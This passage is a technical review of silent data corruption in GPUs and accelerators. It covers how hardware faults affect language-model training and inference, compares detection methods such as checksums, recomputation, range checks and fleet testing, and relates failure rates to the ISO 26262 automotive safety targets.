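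The paper ranks 8-bit floats as the most resilient format because the runs that finished had nearly normal perplexity. If failed runs are also counted, 8-bit floats were the least resilient, though failed runs are at least easy to notice. Half precision had many runs that finished but were damaged, which the paper attributes to the format's wide range. That can't explain the difference from bfloat16, which has a far wider range.

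In some damaged runs, the loss spiked and then either recovered or kept rising. In others, it settled above normal without producing any NaNs, or stayed normal while the weights drifted. Even models whose loss had recovered or never visibly changed did worse on two language tests, one of which asks for a missing word in a children's story. This suggests more harm than Ma and colleagues found, although their seed test shows that models with nearly the same loss can differ in many answers without any fault.

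*LLM-PRISM* partly contradicts Altenbernd and colleagues on where faults matter. Errors in forward outputs and in the gradients passed between layers did serious damage, while errors in the weight gradients did little. The forward faults may have been harmful partly because of their size. The simulated defects could corrupt many values in a block of a matrix, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one chosen bit in the inputs to selected multiplications.

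Wrong weight gradients have a mild effect, and the better explanation is how little the error spreads before gradients are averaged across the 16 GPUs. A wrong weight gradient affects part of one weight matrix, while a wrong forward output can distort the gradients of many layers. The paper instead attributes the mild effect to the averaging, which divides the error by 16. But averaging dilutes the other errors just as much, because they too reach the shared weights only through one GPU's gradients.

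### What the small scale leaves open

Real defects and both kinds of injected fault had broadly similar effects. Most corruption leaves the final loss almost unchanged, but the weights still drift, and a few runs end very badly. The three studies used between one and 16 GPUs, and their largest model had eight billion weights, whereas leading models train on thousands of GPUs for weeks or months.

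Scale could increase or reduce the damage. More replicas dilute a moderate error, but one infinite gradient norm wastes a step for all of them. In half precision, errors silently changed 13.8 percent of runs on the larger GPT-2 and 11.0 percent on the smaller one, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The injected faults were also much more frequent than those in the field. At ByteDance's rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. The effect on training depends on how often the defect corrupts a step and how soon engineers remove the GPU. Measuring the full effect would require training a large model twice, with and without the defective GPU, and each run can cost millions of dollars.

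### Loss curves and NaN alarms

The loss is the easiest signal to watch, but it can miss silent corruption. On Node 10, Ma and colleagues found persistent errors in the calculations and gradients even though the loss curve matched that of a healthy run. Loss spikes also occur in healthy training, so a spike alone doesn't show that the hardware is at fault. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues propose in *OpGuard* to compare two training runs bit by bit instead, because the loss and the gradient norm are noisy and dilute the effect of a single error among millions of operations.

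A NaN alarm is worth having even though it caught few of ByteDance's incidents. In *LLM-PRISM*, skipping the update whenever the loss became NaN or infinite allowed many half-precision runs to recover when they would otherwise have failed. It did not remove the silent damage, and perplexity in the runs that finished could still be several times its normal value. Skipping NaN steps also didn't stop the wide model on Node 10 from diverging after about 1,500 steps. Its gradients were already exploding before the first NaN.

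Another defence limits each gradient separately. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* tested a limit based on each weight's recent gradients. It kept some runs from diverging but didn't prevent the NaN on Node 10. Limits strict enough to help usually made training on healthy hardware somewhat worse.

### Why checksums failed on the defective nodes

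A checksum detects errors in a matrix multiplication by computing the same sum in two ways and looking for a large difference. Ma and colleagues added these checks to every linear layer, but the checks flagged errors frequently only on Node 14. They flagged none on most of the other nodes, even though the researchers knew those nodes were defective.

They give several possible reasons. The check must tolerate ordinary rounding, and the errors may have been too rare or too small to exceed that tolerance. The extra work may have reduced the load on the accelerators and so made the defects less active. The errors may also have occurred outside the matrix multiplications.

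The formula for the check's tolerance assumes that the number of terms in each sum times the number format's rounding unit is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, this product is about 0.0005 with 32-bit floats but 32 with bfloat16, and in bfloat16 the check raised false alarms on healthy nodes. The researchers therefore ran it in 32-bit floats, where different errors may occur.

Checksums can work in training if they allow for this. Lei and colleagues use the more precise sums inside the GPU's matrix units and treat a mismatch only as a reason for suspicion. Their system then repeats the suspicious calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the results bit by bit. It slowed training by 0.86 percent on jobs of around 10,000 GPUs.

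### Recomputing a step

Altenbernd and colleagues look for harmful updates instead of individual errors. At each step, they calculate the typical size of the weight changes in every group of weights and take the largest, $R$. They recompute the step if

$$|R_t - R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{0.05\,\sqrt{\Delta G}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average change in $R$ during warm-up and $\Delta G$ is the rise in the gradient norm since the last step. If the norm rises by 1, $R$ must change by 20 times the usual amount to set off the alarm. If the norm rises by 100, twice the usual amount is enough. A norm that is infinite or NaN always triggers a recomputation.

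The researchers tested recomputation over 10,000 training steps. About every 100 steps, they injected a fault lasting one to five steps into the two backward routines where faults did the most damage. Without protection, the loss of the model with 60 million weights rose from 3.50 to 3.61, equivalent to losing 30 to 40 steps of progress per fault. With recomputation, the loss was 3.50, and models with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights also matched their fault-free loss. The check slowed training by about 1 percent. But the researchers switched the faults off during recomputation, and a real defect could corrupt the repeated step too.

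Xia and colleagues tested the same method with faults in many parts of the network and got weaker results. With ten corrupted values per injection, the method cut the rise in perplexity by about 40 percent, from 4.04 to 2.49 in one model and from 5.43 to 3.24 in the other. An alarm for loss spikes made almost no difference. With 100,000 corrupted values, unprotected training broke down, while the method kept the rise to 1.25 and 1.14. The method seems to catch large errors better than small ones that accumulate. It also slowed training by 11 to 12 percent here, far more than in the original study.

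Xia and colleagues' system computes the queries and keys twice and checks for unusual jumps elsewhere in the forward pass. It also multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards. This helps because flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks a gradient, which does much less harm than enlarging it with a flip from 0 to 1. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the bfloat16 exponent bits 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from the left makes it 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the exponent bits are 01111010, and the same flip makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller.

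With ten corrupted values, this scaling alone reduced the rise in perplexity to 0.07 and 0.25. It doesn't protect against a flip of the top exponent bit, which is still 0. Used alone, it also failed with 100,000 corrupted values. The complete system kept the rise below 0.2 in all four tests and slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. The faults in these tests were all transient, so they never corrupted both calculations in the same way.

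*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) runs every operation in training twice. It limits the slowdown by using idle GPU time and a common memory-saving method that already recomputes activations during the backward pass. On up to 32 GPUs, training took 3 to 14 percent longer than without protection. However, comparing two runs on the same circuit won't reveal a defect that gives the same wrong result every time.

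### Shadow replicas and replay

Because the checksums failed, Ma and colleagues propose a shadow replica, an extra copy of the model on separate hardware. At each step, it repeats the work of one ordinary replica, and the system compares the two sets of gradients before averaging. Google used a related method for Gemini, where spare machines scanned for corruption.

In a job with 1,000 replicas, a shadow replica adds only about 0.1 percent to the hardware, but it checks each replica just once every 1,000 steps, so it is slow to find rare errors. It would take at most 1,000 steps to find a defect that corrupts every step, and about 100,000 steps on average to find one that corrupts only one step in a hundred. The check also requires healthy machines to produce results that match to the last bit.

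Replay usually starts after something has looked wrong. Lei and colleagues describe how ByteDance divides a cluster into groups in two different ways and repeats the same work in each group. For example, 100 machines can form a ten-by-ten grid. If one row and one column give wrong results, the faulty machine is where they cross.

Finding an intermittent defect by replay can take many attempts. Lei and colleagues ran a small training job 50 times on a GPU they knew to be defective, and the loss differed in only one run. If that rate is typical for that GPU, engineers would need about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error.

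Once engineers have found the faulty GPU, they usually return to an earlier checkpoint. That removes the damage only if the checkpoint predates the first error. On a machine like Node 10, where the loss never showed a problem, they would not know how far back to go.

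## Checks that catch silent corruption in deployed models

Engineers who discover corruption during training can return to an earlier checkpoint, but a deployed model has usually delivered its answer by the time anyone discovers the error. A check must therefore detect the error while the model is running, or find the faulty chip before it corrupts many more answers.

### Range checks

A range check compares each activation with the values that occur in fault-free runs. Li and colleagues set the limits by running the network on representative inputs and recording the lowest and highest activation in every layer. They then widen the range by 10 percent at each end to reduce false alarms, so a layer with activations between −40 and 100 gets limits of −44 and 110. Each network needs this learning step only once.

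In the deployment step, the accelerator finishes a layer and leaves the results in its main on-chip buffer as input for the next layer. While the accelerator computes that layer, the host processor searches the buffer for values outside the limits. Checking each activation takes two comparisons, far fewer operations than the hundreds or thousands of multiplications that produced it.

Li and colleagues tested the check with 180,000 bit flips, one per run, in three image networks and four number formats. Its average recall, the share of flips changing the top label that it caught, was 92.5 percent. They also report an average precision of 90.21 percent, but they define precision as the share of all injected faults that did not cause an unnecessary alarm, whereas it normally means the share of alarms that are justified. If 1 percent of flips are harmful, 1,000 flips would cause about 9 justified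 alarms and 98 unnecessary ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be justified. The paper's introduction gives a precision of 97.84 percent and a recall of 92.08 percent for selected networks and formats.

The unnecessary alarms in this test all came from real flips, and each would require only a rerun. Since every run contained a fault, the test doesn't show how often an unusual picture would set off the alarm on a healthy chip.

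Li and colleagues estimate that the check cuts the failure rate of the Eyeriss accelerator by 96 percent with 32-bit floats, from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT, but by only 70 percent with half precision, from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT. Half precision has a much smaller range, so more of its wrong values probably stay within the limits. They left out two fixed-point formats and ConvNet, the most vulnerable of their networks, because wrong values in those cases are too close to normal ones for the check to work well.

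A wrong value within the limits can still change the answer. In the earlier example, one neuron feeds the "truck" score with a weight of 0.01 and the "bird" score with a weight of 0.03. Suppose the upper limit for its layer is 110. If a flip raises the neuron's output to 32,768, the check flags it. But if "truck" leads "bird" by 9 to 8 and a flip raises the output from 0 to 60, "truck" rises to 9.6 and "bird" to 9.8, so the network answers "bird" and the check flags nothing. The check also usually misses values corrupted to zero, which is a serious gap because they made up about half of the corrupted values in the GPU simulation by Tung and colleagues.

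### Clipping values and watching distributions

Some methods limit a wrong value instead of raising an alarm. Ranger, which Zitao Chen, Guanpeng Li and Karthik Pattabiraman published in 2021, restricts activations to their normal range. With a limit of 110, it would reduce a corrupted activation of 32,768 to 110. If the correct scores are 9 for "truck" and 2 for "bird", the remaining error changes them to 10.1 and 5.3, and the answer stays "truck". The network doesn't have to run again, but the activation is still wrong, and many such errors can add up.

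Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, tested another method that clips values, called RedNet. As they flipped more neighbouring bits in memory, the accuracy of the image network ResNet-50 fell steadily, dropping below 10 percent after 1,600 flips. A decision-making model's accuracy fell below 10 percent after only 32 flips. The researchers attribute the second result to RedNet's changes to the model's activation functions, the steps such as ReLU that follow the multiplications.

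Dr.DNA detects and corrects errors using the distribution of activations. A simple average shows why this can help. Suppose a layer has 10,000 activations with an average of 2. If a fault sets a quarter of them to zero, the average falls to about 1.5, even though every value is within the limits. But if a single activation rises from 0 to 60, the average rises by only 0.006, which is too little to notice. In the *SAVE* tests, Dr.DNA kept accuracy within about 1 percent of normal through about 4,000 flips.

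For large services, Meta describes a method called divergence detection, which records each neuron's typical outputs. Because this takes a lot of computation, an operator can apply it to a sample of requests. If the sample is one request in a hundred, the method will miss at least 99 percent of one-off errors. If a defect distorts every answer, the method would check one of those answers after about a hundred requests.

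Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *Special Session*, check only one number, either the maximum, the mean or the sum of the first layer's outputs. They tested this on two small image networks and set the limit at the highest value from fault-free runs on 10,000 images. When a run exceeds the limit, the chip repeats the calculation. If the second result is normal, the fault was transient and the run continues. Otherwise the system halts.

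This check stopped about 96 percent of the runs in which a flip would have changed the label, and raised an unnecessary alarm in less than 0.43 percent of the others. It also saves the time the later layers would have spent on a corrupted calculation. But the experiment used only 385 different flips per network, each with 100 images. In 32-bit floats, about a dozen of those flips would hit the top exponent bit, so the 96 percent figure probably depends on a small number of distinct faults. All the flips affected the first layer, and a check there can't detect errors that begin in later layers.

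Other researchers have proposed running the network again on the same picture when its confidence is low. Angione and colleagues advise against relying on confidence, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

The best place for a range check depends on the network. Li and colleagues recommend putting it after a normalization layer, so that it doesn't flag errors that normalization has already absorbed. In a transformer, it probably belongs before normalization, because afterwards an enormous value may be back within the limits even though most of the information around it is gone.

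### Checksums

A checksum can catch a wrong result of a matrix multiplication even if the value looks normal. Suppose a layer multiplies the activations $A$ by the weights $W$:

$$AW=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of the product add up to 62 and 72. The chip can also calculate these sums without using the product. It adds up the columns of $A$, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies the result by $W$:

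$$\begin{pmatrix}4&6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}62&72\end{pmatrix}$$

If a bit flip in the product changes 50 (110010 in binary) to 18 (010010), the second column adds up to 40 instead of 72, so the check fails.

The chip can also check the rows. The rows of $W$ add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by these sums gives 41 and 93, the correct row sums of the product. After the flip, the second row adds up to 61 instead of 93, so the error must be where the second row and the second column cross. Both sums are 32 too low, so the chip can add 32 to the wrong number and restore the 50.

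The column check adds about one multiplication for every $m$ that the layer already performs, where $m$ is the number of rows in $A$. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.1 percent more multiplications. But when a language model writes text for a single user, $A$ has only one row, so its column sums equal $A$ and the check repeats the whole multiplication. The row check needs less computation in this case, because the weights are constant and the chip can add up the rows of $W$ in advance.

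Sums prepared in advance also reveal a wrong weight. If the 8 in $W$ flips to 0 before the multiplication, the second column of the product becomes 6 and 18. The column check passes because it uses the same wrong weight and gets 24, which matches the column's sum. The row check fails because the row sums from the original weights are 41 and 93, but the rows of the product add up to 25 and 61. Either check can miss errors that cancel out. For example, the column check misses the errors if one number is 32 too high and another in the same column is 32 too low.

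With integers, the two sums match exactly as long as neither exceeds the format's range. Floating-point sums usually differ slightly because of rounding, so the check needs a tolerance. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 4 apart, so rounding a result to bfloat16 can change it by up to 2. In a column of 100 such numbers, the rounding errors partly cancel but still typically add up to about 12. A tolerance of 50 would prevent nearly all false alarms but would also miss the error of 32 from the example. Checking the sums before the chip rounds them to bfloat16 allows a much tighter tolerance.

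Checksums don't carry over to nonlinear steps. For example, −3 and 5 add up to 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. But applying ReLU to each number first gives 0 and 5, which add up to 5, so the sums differ even without an error. The chip must therefore check each matrix multiplication separately and protect ReLU, softmax and normalization another way, such as by calculating them twice.

### Checking only the errors that matter

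Many errors in a language model are harmless, so repeating a multiplication after every checksum mismatch wastes time and energy. In *ReaLM*, Xie and colleagues propose a circuit that triggers a repeat only when the errors look dangerous. Extra adders at the edge of a systolic array compute the checksums. The circuit ignores mismatches below a certain size, counts the rest and repeats the multiplication if there are too many.

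These limits come from experiments that injected errors into different parts of the model. Most parts tolerated a few very large errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones. The attention step's output projection and the down-projection didn't tolerate even a few large errors.

The aim is to save energy by running the chip at a voltage so low that the chip makes occasional timing errors. One simulation added these errors to the calculation of the attention keys in a model with 1.3 billion weights. At 0.72 volts instead of the normal 0.9, perplexity rose by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it. The chip used 23 percent less energy than with earlier methods. The added circuits increased its area by 1.42 percent and its power use by 1.79 percent. In the most sensitive layers, the energy saving was only about 3 percent.

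*ReaLM* lets some corruption through by design, since its limits allow perplexity to rise by up to 0.3. Xie and colleagues also leave out permanent faults, which they consider relatively easy to detect, but many defective GPUs passed synthetic tests in *SDCs in the Wild*, which suggests that detection is harder than that. A checksum can expose a permanent defect too, but repeating the multiplication at a higher voltage may not correct the result.

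Huang and colleagues reduce the work of checking by applying checksums only to layers whose output is no longer than their input, including the down-projection and the attention output projection. The method recovered 80.04 to 90.31 percent of the accuracy lost to faults, depending on the model and the test, so a loss of 4 percentage points would shrink to between 0.4 and 0.8 points.

The protected layers account for about 31 percent of the matrix arithmetic. Huang and colleagues use this share to estimate the overhead relative to checking every layer, but it doesn't measure the slowdown, because text generation often depends more on how fast the weights can be read from memory than on arithmetic, and checksums add memory traffic. Their method uses column sums, so it would miss a bit flip that corrupted a weight before the multiplication.

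### Repeating the calculation

Running a calculation twice can reveal an error in any step, including the nonlinear ones, even if the wrong value looks plausible. If the two results differ, the system can't tell which is right and has to run the calculation again. With three copies, it can take a majority vote, so two votes for "truck" outweigh one for "bird". Running two copies doubles the computation, and running three triples it. Angione and colleagues cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international document on AI and functional safety, which proposes taking such a vote across different types of hardware. A flaw in one chip design is then less likely to affect every copy.

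Designers can also duplicate individual storage cells, which Li and colleagues considered for the latches in an accelerator's arithmetic units. A triplicated latch takes up 3.5 times the area of an ordinary one and fails a million times less often. A simpler design that suppresses particle strikes takes up 1.15 times the area and fails 6.3 times less often. Flips in the high bits do most of the harm, so designers can reserve the strongest protection for those bits. For AlexNet, a suitable mixture cut the latches' failure rate 100-fold and increased their area by 20 to 25 percent. This also works with narrow number formats, where range checks are weak. It doesn't help if the multiplier itself is defective, because all three copies of the latch would store the same wrong result.

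Repeating a calculation on the same defective chip can fail to reveal an error for a similar reason. If a multiplier always returns 14 for 3 × 5, the second result matches the first and the comparison passes. *ITHICA* calls this a consistent error. With an inconsistent error, the same instruction can give different results for the same inputs, depending on what else is happening in the chip.

Even a permanent fault can cause inconsistent errors. In an example from *ITHICA*, a stuck signal in a simulated processor always indicated that a number was ready for use. The first of two identical multiplications started before the number had arrived from memory and used zero instead. By the time the second one started, the number had arrived, so its result was correct.

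Researchers from Stanford and Google added repeated instructions to test programs and ran them on more than 3,000 suspect or confirmed defective CPU servers. Comparing the results of the repeated instructions exposed 39 percent more defective servers than the programs' own checks of their final output did. On one server, two identical multiplications that probably used the same faulty unit gave two different wrong results. By their figures, the programs' own checks also caught about six servers that the comparisons missed, perhaps because the repeated instructions gave the same wrong result each time.

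These servers may make repetition look more effective than it would be elsewhere. Factory tests find consistent errors more easily, so the defects that reach a data centre are more likely to be inconsistent. GPUs may also behave differently, since some of ByteDance's defective GPUs went wrong every time engineers reran the same workload. Repeating a computation on the same GPU might therefore give the same wrong answer.

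Repeating every arithmetic instruction made the programs take 2.22 times as long, or 1.56 times as long with less frequent checks. That is acceptable for a test but too slow for most services.

Running the two calculations under different conditions can help. One of the servers failed only when the second instruction came eight positions after the first. Another failed only when the program cleared data from the processor's cache between the two. Running the second calculation on a different chip is even better, if healthy chips give matching results.

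### Generating the first token twice

For language models, Huang and colleagues propose repeating only the step that picks the first token. The model processes the last prompt token a second time with the same key-value cache, and the system compares the two resulting tokens. If they differ, it discards the run and starts over.

In tests with calculation faults, this check caught 82.20 percent of those that lowered accuracy. It increased the time to the first token by 3.37 percent, or about 17 milliseconds if the first token normally appears after half a second.

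Most of the missed faults had corrupted the cache, which both attempts read, so the two choices could agree on the same wrong token. A flipped weight could also affect both attempts in the same way. The tests covered only faults up to the first token. A later error, such as a plus sign that becomes a minus sign halfway through a solution, would occur after the comparison. The method suits only models that pick tokens without randomness, because random choices could differ even on healthy hardware.

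Huang and colleagues also tried adding worked examples to the prompt, which makes the model more tolerant of faults but doesn't detect them. When faults occurred at the first-token stage, the examples raised Phi's score on the ARC science questions from 78.46 to 81.76 percent, and its score without faults barely changed. Very long prompts can reduce accuracy, so the best number of examples depends on the task.

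### Protecting memory with software

ECC is the usual protection for memory, but many cheaper GPUs lack it, and it can't correct several flips in the same word. *SAVE* is a software alternative for the GPUs in cars, drones and satellites. It relies on a small area of memory that is free of flips, about 5 to 6 megabytes on Orin, an Nvidia chip for such devices. Running an entire network there would take more than 1,000 times as long, because data would constantly have to move in and out.

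The system first analyses the network, which takes less than ten seconds, and sorts the bits of each value into three groups:

- **Robust bits** have almost no effect on the result. The lowest mantissa bits are an example.
- **Ranging bits** are those that a range check can verify. If a 32-bit float must lie between 0.15 and 0.26, its first eight bits are always 00111110, and flipping any of them puts the value out of range.
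- **Vulnerable bits** are all the others. A flip there can go unnoticed unless the system recomputes the value.

Zheng and colleagues compared this analysis with the actual effect of flipping each of the 374 million weight bits in the image network ResNet-18. The analysis classed 76.5 percent of the bits as robust, and flipping those bits never caused harm. Flipping nearly half of the remaining bits was also harmless, so the system protects more bits than it needs to.

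During a run, *SAVE* prioritizes values with many vulnerable bits for safe memory. The weights stay in ordinary memory because the CPU has a clean copy. After each layer, the CPU fetches the weights from the GPU and compares them with its own copy while the GPU works on the next layer. The system checks the range of other values in ordinary memory and recomputes their vulnerable bits. If it finds an error, the GPU restarts from the affected layer.

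With *SAVE*, ResNet-50 kept its accuracy despite 4,096 flipped bits, while three neighbouring flips were enough to push the unprotected model's accuracy below 5 percent. Answers took about 8 percent longer on average with *SAVE*, compared with three times as long when running three copies. In a test with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, the delay was 10 to 15 percent because shorter numbers have fewer robust bits. *SAVE* also needs 20 percent more CPU capacity and room for a second copy of the weights.

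In the paper's comparison with ECC, Zheng and colleagues count accuracy as zero when ECC detects a double flip and stops the program. That makes sense for a drone that needs an answer immediately, but it means the comparison includes failures that are not silent corruption.

*SAVE* assumes that bits in registers and caches never flip and that every result in the safe memory is correct. If a defective multiplier writes a wrong number there, the system won't detect the error. It is therefore better suited to errors caused by radiation and unstable voltage than to those caused by the defective arithmetic and control circuits found in data centres.

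Zheng and colleagues have not yet adapted the system to the key-value cache of a language model. They suggest that chatbots need it less because users can easily recognize an irrelevant answer. But a fault can also produce a fluent answer with one wrong number, which is harder to notice.

### Testing chips in service

Operators also test the chips themselves, because factory tests don't find every defect. Angione and colleagues calculate that a test covering 99 percent of possible faults would miss about 10 million in a chip with a billion gates. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) argues that defective chips get past factory tests at least ten times as often as the industry's targets allow.

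Meta has developed several tools to detect silent data corruption. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes the first two, Fleetscanner and Ripple. Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of use for maintenance, such as a firmware upgrade. If a machine fails a test, Meta isolates it and tests it further, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*.

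Meta said in 2025 that Fleetscanner tests all its machines every 45 to 60 days. A defect that appears just after a test could corrupt results for up to two months before the next test. Ripple runs tests that last from milliseconds to seconds alongside a machine's normal work, and covers the fleet within days. Neither tool can find a defect that its tests don't trigger.

A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for processor cores that behave abnormally without running tests on them. Instead, it analyses exceptions, the error conditions that programs raise as they run. Meta says it outperforms test-based methods by 41 percent, but it could miss a core that produces wrong numbers without ever causing an exception.

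An operator can also run a model on inputs with known answers. Meta does this for training by running a few training steps of a model known to work, but warns that the test verifies the hardware only for that one set of values.

*ITHICA* shows how hard a defect can be to reproduce. The researchers took instructions that had failed on known defective servers and ran each one alone in a loop for 100 hours per test, using both the original inputs and new random ones. Only one server failed again. Another failed when the test included a short sequence of surrounding instructions, and the others needed longer programs. Even with the same program and inputs, an error could take from a few seconds to nearly an hour to appear. Passing a test that lasts a few minutes is therefore weak evidence that a server is healthy.

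Tests based on real workloads can catch more defects. Of the 23 defective GPUs in *SDCs in the Wild*, ten failed offline tests that used production workloads. The other 13 were found only when they disrupted training. The operator of a deployed model could similarly record real requests and replay them on several chips, under conditions in which healthy chips give identical results.

To find a faulty group of GPUs, ByteDance compares short fingerprints of the results at the boundaries between groups of layers, which slows training by only about 3 percent. Operators also have to repeat their tests throughout a chip's life, since defects can appear late.

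*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* reports that the training-failure rate on AMD's MI350X GPUs in Meta's training clusters had fallen to less than half its peak by October 2026, as engineers dealt with silent corruption and two kinds of memory problems. The rate combines all three problems, so it doesn't show how much silent corruption declined. It would also leave out errors that nobody noticed.

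## Why undetected errors weaken trust in deployed systems

Developers usually deploy a network because it did well on a test. The argument that silent corruption weakens this evidence has four steps:

1. A test measures how often the network is right when the hardware computes correctly.
2. A silent error breaks that condition, and nobody receives a warning.
3. The people and programs that use the output treat it as normal.
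4. The test score alone therefore sets no limit on how often the deployed system is wrong.

Let $e$ be the error rate in the test, $q$ the share of answers that the system computes while a fault is corrupting the calculation, and $e_f$ the error rate among those answers. The error rate in service is then

$$P(\text{wrong}) = (1-q)\,e + q\,e_f$$

The test estimates only $e$. Even if every corrupted answer were wrong, the total error rate could not exceed $e + q$, where $q$ is the rate of corrupted answers, so anyone who wants to limit the risk also needs a limit on $q$. The disagreement is about whether $q$ is large enough to matter.

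An accuracy test can't rule out silent data corruption in deployed systems. At 30 images per second, a test with 10,000 images takes less than six minutes. For the most error-prone buffer that Li and colleagues studied, the chance that a particle strike changes a label in that time is about one in 120 million. The score may reflect errors caused by a defect in the test machine, but it won't reflect errors caused by defects in other machines.

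Meta describes a case in which one wrong calculation caused rows to go missing in an application built on Spark, a data-processing system. A program or person reading such a table gets no warning that rows are missing. Meta also warns that corrupted results can reach thousands of users and bypass privacy or integrity policies. For example, if a network scores posts for rule violations, one wrong score can let a forbidden post through.

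### A hang compared with a silent collapse

A model can pass its test and later stop working correctly without any warning. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) aimed short electromagnetic pulses at a small USB accelerator running image networks. At the most sensitive spots, 18 to 31 percent of trials left the network labelling fewer than 5 percent of images correctly until someone reloaded the model. The software interface reported no problem.

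Pulses had the same effect when the device was idle with a model already loaded. A check at loading time would have missed the problem because the model was still intact then. The pulses came from a coil right next to the exposed chip, so the percentages don't predict how often such collapses happen in normal use.

Other pulses made the device hang. The researchers' watchdog program waited five seconds for a response and then switched the USB power off and on. The same kind of disturbance could therefore cause a delay of a few seconds if the device stopped responding, or spoil every later answer if it kept responding.

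A hang can trigger a fallback because the response is missing, but an engineer has to add a way to detect the collapse. Kučerák and colleagues suggest running a reference image with a known answer from time to time. In a system that processes 30 images per second, one reference image per second would add about 3 percent to the work and usually expose a collapse within a second or two. This check could easily miss smaller corruption that leaves the reference answer unchanged.

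### From a bit flip to failures per day

To see how large the risk from particle strikes might be, take the main on-chip buffer in the accelerator that Li and colleagues studied. It holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits. With ConvNet, 69.7 percent of flips in this buffer changed the label. Multiplying the raw fault rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit by the buffer's size and this SDC probability gives

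$$20.49 \times 6.125 \times 0.697 = 87.47 \text{ FIT}$$

That is one failure in about 11.4 million hours. AlexNet uses the same buffer, but only 0.16 percent of flips changed its label, which gives 0.20 FIT. The table converts these rates into intervals between failures and includes the sum over all four buffer types. The last row shows the 10 FIT target that engineers associate with ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles.

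| | FIT | One device | One million devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, main buffer | 87.47 | one in 1,300 years | about two a day |
| ConvNet, all buffers | 156.6 | one in 730 years | almost four a day |
| AlexNet, main buffer | 0.20 | one in 570,000 years | one in about 200 days |
| AlexNet, all buffers | 3.2 | one in 36,000 years | one in 13 days |
| 10 FIT target | 10 | one in 11,400 years | one in four days |

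These intervals assume that the devices run continuously. If each device is in a car driven one hour a day, the intervals are 24 times as long, and a million cars running ConvNet would together have a failure in the main buffer about every 11 days.

The rates are 2017 estimates for unprotected hardware. ECC would correct the single flips that Li and colleagues injected, so a buffer with ECC should have far lower rates. They also scaled up an older chip design to imitate a newer one. They multiplied their raw fault rate by 0.65 to correct for a mistake in the measurement behind it.

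The totals for all buffers may be too low, because the paper's figures for the smaller memories are inconsistent. The paper's rate of 3.00 FIT for AlexNet's weight memory implies a size of about 4.6 megabits, but it lists 1,344 processing units with 3.52 kilobytes of weight memory each, which makes 37 megabits. At that size, the weight memory alone would reach 24 FIT, and AlexNet would miss the 10 FIT target instead of meeting it easily.

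Li and colleagues conclude that an unprotected accelerator can exceed the standard's failure-rate limit by orders of magnitude. In their published rates, only ConvNet exceeds 10 FIT, by a factor of about 16, and a network with only ten labels would be an unlikely choice for a car. Their conclusion depends on what the standard requires and how much of the 10 FIT the accelerator may use.

### What ISO 26262 asks for

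The standard sorts safety functions into levels by risk, and ASIL D is the strictest. A table from Texas Instruments (2020) lists targets of at most 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. Airbags and antilock brakes are typical ASIL D systems, while brake lights fall under B or C.

Li and colleagues write both that ISO 26262 "suggests" a limit of 10 FIT for the whole chip and that it "requires" one. Neither wording is quite right for the current edition, which dates from 2018. According to Infineon, the metric concerns violations of a safety goal, such as "the car must brake for obstacles". A wrong label for a single camera image may not violate that goal. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version*, a 2018 paper, adds that the current edition averages the failure probability over the whole system's operational lifetime.

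The standard also offers 10 FIT as a possible source for a target, so a manufacturer can justify a different target. The table of contents of ISO (2018) lists an alternative method, which evaluates each cause of a violation separately. An annex shows how to divide a failure budget between two systems.

If the whole chip is allowed 10 FIT, the accelerator gets only part of that. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) divides the budget by chip area, which gives this small accelerator between 0.12 and 0.27 FIT. AlexNet's 3.2 FIT would be far above that, though a larger accelerator would also be allowed more.

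A manufacturer can't confirm such rates by testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chip stays below 10 FIT, it would need about 300 million hours of operation without a failure, which would take 1,000 chips 34 years. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from assumptions about raw faults and masking, and errors in those assumptions carry over into the safety case.

ASIL D also requires that roughly 99 percent or more of the relevant hardware fault rate be either harmless on its own or covered by a safety mechanism. In AlexNet, 3.17 percent of bit flips in the weight memory changed the label. If every changed label violated a safety goal, only 96.8 percent of the faults in that memory would be harmless, so the memory would probably need ECC or another check even if its FIT rate were acceptable.

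These targets don't cover the network's ordinary mistakes, because the hardware part of the standard doesn't address nominal performance (ISO, 2018). If a network running on a healthy chip labels a truck as a bird, the hardware has still met its specification. The same mistake counts as a hardware failure when a bit flip causes it, although the passenger is in equal danger in both cases.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that safety standards set no failure probabilities for software because software fails systematically, not at random. The paper proposes setting a target failure probability for components that learn from data, derived from the target for the whole safety function. Engineers could then compare a network's own mistakes and its hardware errors on one scale.

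ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of a new edition on October 14, 2026. The draft's scope still excludes nominal performance.

### Networks already make many mistakes

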